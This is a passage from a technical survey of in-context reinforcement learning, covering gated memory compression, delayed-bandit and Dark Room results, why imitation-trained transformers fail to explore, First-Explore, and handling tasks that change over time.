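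When the working memory is full, a second transformer compresses its contents, together with the old long-term memory z, into a candidate summary c. A gate then mixes old and new:

g = σ(W_g · [z, c] + b_g)

δ = tanh(W_δ · [z, c] + b_δ)

z_new = (1 − g) · z + g · (c + δ)

Here [z, c] joins the vectors z and c, and W_g, W_δ, b_g and b_δ are learned weights. The function σ keeps each entry of the gate g between 0 and 1, and δ is a small correction to the candidate. The closer an entry of g is to 1, the more the corrected candidate replaces the old value. For example, if an entry of z is 0.2, its corrected candidate is 0.8 and its gate is 0.25, the new entry is 0.35. The program then clears all but the last few transitions from working memory, and the agent continues.

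The compressor first learns to produce summaries from which another network can reconstruct the original tokens. It then trains with the action network to predict the source's actions, so it learns to keep the information that helps predict them.

The clearest test of this memory is the delayed bandit described earlier, in which unrewarded distractor steps separate two sets of 50 pulls. Ma and colleagues trained on 1,000 bandits with 50 distractor steps and tested on 100 new ones. At that delay, both the recurrent model and Algorithm Distillation with a long context remembered the earlier pulls, and the recurrent model lost slightly less reward. When the delay grew to 100 and then 200 steps, the recurrent model still matched UCB, the source algorithm, but the long-context model performed much worse.

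This does not show that full attention is unsuitable for long delays. The long context could hold all 300 transitions of the longest test, so nothing had dropped out. But the network learns a separate vector for each position in its context, and the training records contained only 150 transitions, so the vectors for later positions had probably never been trained. The recurrent model avoids this problem because its context never grows beyond 165 tokens. ReLIC, which encodes positions differently, handled contexts eight times as long as those in its training.

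The table compares the recurrent model with ordinary Algorithm Distillation. The first two numeric columns give context length in tokens (three per transition), and the third gives the recurrent model's computation per action as a share of the ordinary model's.

| Environment | Ordinary context | Recurrent context | Computation | Performance of the recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed bandit | 900 | 165 | 16% | Better, especially with long delays |
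| Dark Room, 9 × 9 | 240 | 90 | 19% | Better |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 300 | 216 | 42% | Better |
| Meta-World, new goals for familiar tasks | 1,200 | 300 | 7% | Similar or better |

In Key-to-Door, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer did better than either model, but it trained on optimal actions. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to their source algorithm, which was far from optimal.

They name unstable training as the main limitation, and longer histories would make it worse. With the Meta-World settings, the model compresses its memory every 60 transitions, so an XLand-100B history would require about 2,000 compressions. In training, the error signal travels back through only the last six compressions, so nothing directly trains the model to keep a fact it will need 1,000 transitions later, although the gate may happen to preserve it.

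### When predicting the best action leads to exploration

Memory helps only if the agent has found useful information to remember. Vintix II, for example, did far better on new robot-arm tasks when it was given demonstrations than when it started without them, and language models were worse at gathering evidence than at interpreting it.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer's loss does not reward gathering information, but the model still explores because it samples its actions. This works well on slot-machine problems, because trying a promising lever is also how the model learns about it.

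Sampling fails when the most informative action is never the best one. Suppose one of 100 doors pays 10 coins whenever the player opens it, and the others pay nothing. For one coin, the player can instead spend a turn reading a note that names the right door. With 20 turns, a player who reads the note first earns 19 × 10 − 1 = 189 coins. A player who samples from the possible best actions tries one new door after another and earns on average

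(10 / 100) × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 21 coins

Whoever labels the training data already knows the right door, so "read the note" is never the label. A perfectly trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer therefore gives that action zero probability. The model would follow a note someone else had put in its context, but it would never pay to read one. This is consistent with the guarantee of Lee and colleagues, who proved only that the average loss shrinks over time. Over 1,000 turns, the sampler would lose about 495 coins before it found the door, compared with 11 for an agent that reads the note.

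Algorithm Distillation explores only as well as its source algorithm. Training on total reward, by contrast, gives credit for reading the note and can improve exploration. In Dark Room, ReLIC's return in the first episode was 32, while the imitation methods scored below 2. The comparison is uneven, partly because Elawady and colleagues took the other scores from Lee and colleagues' published results. Another reason is that the Decision-Pretrained Transformer adds an episode to its context only when the episode ends, so it cannot keep track of where it has already looked during its first attempt.

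### Training exploration separately

Training on total reward can also teach an agent not to explore. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, trace the problem to the start of training, when the agent cannot yet use what it finds. Suppose a safe lever always pays 6 coins, while one of ten others pays 10 and the rest pay nothing. Finding the 10-coin lever is worthwhile only if the agent then keeps pulling it. An agent that returns to it less than 56% of the time, and otherwise picks among the ten at random, averages less than 6 coins per pull. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the safe lever, and once it stops exploring, it gets no practice at using what exploration finds.

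First-Explore trains two policies that share a transformer and differ only in the last layer. The explore policy plays an episode, and the exploit policy then plays one with the record of all exploration so far in its context. The exploit policy learns to imitate its own episodes that equal or beat the best return so far. The explore policy learns to imitate its own episodes that led the exploit policy to a new best return. The explore policy's own rewards don't count, so it can explore in ways that earn little reward. After training, a program tests how many episodes the agent should explore before switching to exploiting to get the highest total reward.

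The table shows total reward on a bandit with a safe but second-rate arm and on two search tasks. VariBAD keeps an explicit estimate of which task it is in, and HyperX adds a bonus for visiting new states.

| Method | Bandit | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | – | – |
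| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

When Norman and Clune changed two of the tasks so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward, the rival methods improved substantially, which supports their diagnosis. Thompson sampling came close to First-Explore on the bandit, so this failure comes from training on total reward, not from posterior sampling. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA may have the same weakness, since it played its first episode the same way regardless of how many episodes were left.

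First-Explore explores for the same number of episodes in every task, even if it finds the best option right away. Its explore policy gets credit only when the next exploit episode scores higher than all earlier ones. If it takes one episode to find a key and another to find the door it opens, the first may earn no credit.

### When the task changes

So far, more memory has meant more evidence about the same task, but old evidence can mislead if the task changes. Suppose a player has won on 70 of 100 pulls of the right slot machine and 3 of 10 pulls of the left one, and the odds then swap. A player who relies on overall averages will typically never switch, because the right machine's average takes another 100 pulls to fall to 50% and never drops below 30%. A player who counts only the last 20 pulls sees that average fall to 50% after ten pulls. But if the odds regularly swap back, this player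 discards results that will soon be useful again.

Run and Ding therefore define a piece of context as valid if using it improves decisions in the present environment, regardless of its age, its similarity to the present situation or its past success. Some of the memory designs above could do badly by this standard. Schmied and colleagues' retrieval favours episodes with high returns, which may be the ones that no longer apply after the environment changes. ReLIC shuffles past episodes during training because their order carries no information in a house where nothing moves. If someone moved the apple, the agent would have little basis for favouring the latest sighting over an older one.

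Training data can cause the same problem. A perfect predictor trained only on tasks that never change would treat a long losing streak as bad luck, because the odds never swapped in its training data. Some recent research on lifelong and continual in-context reinforcement learning addresses changing tasks, but as of July 2026 Run and Ding found no shared standard for reporting the results. They warn that average return can hide the difference between an agent that recovers soon after each change and one that fails badly after every change but plays well in between. They recommend measuring how long recovery takes and checking whether an agent follows old or new evidence when its context contains both.
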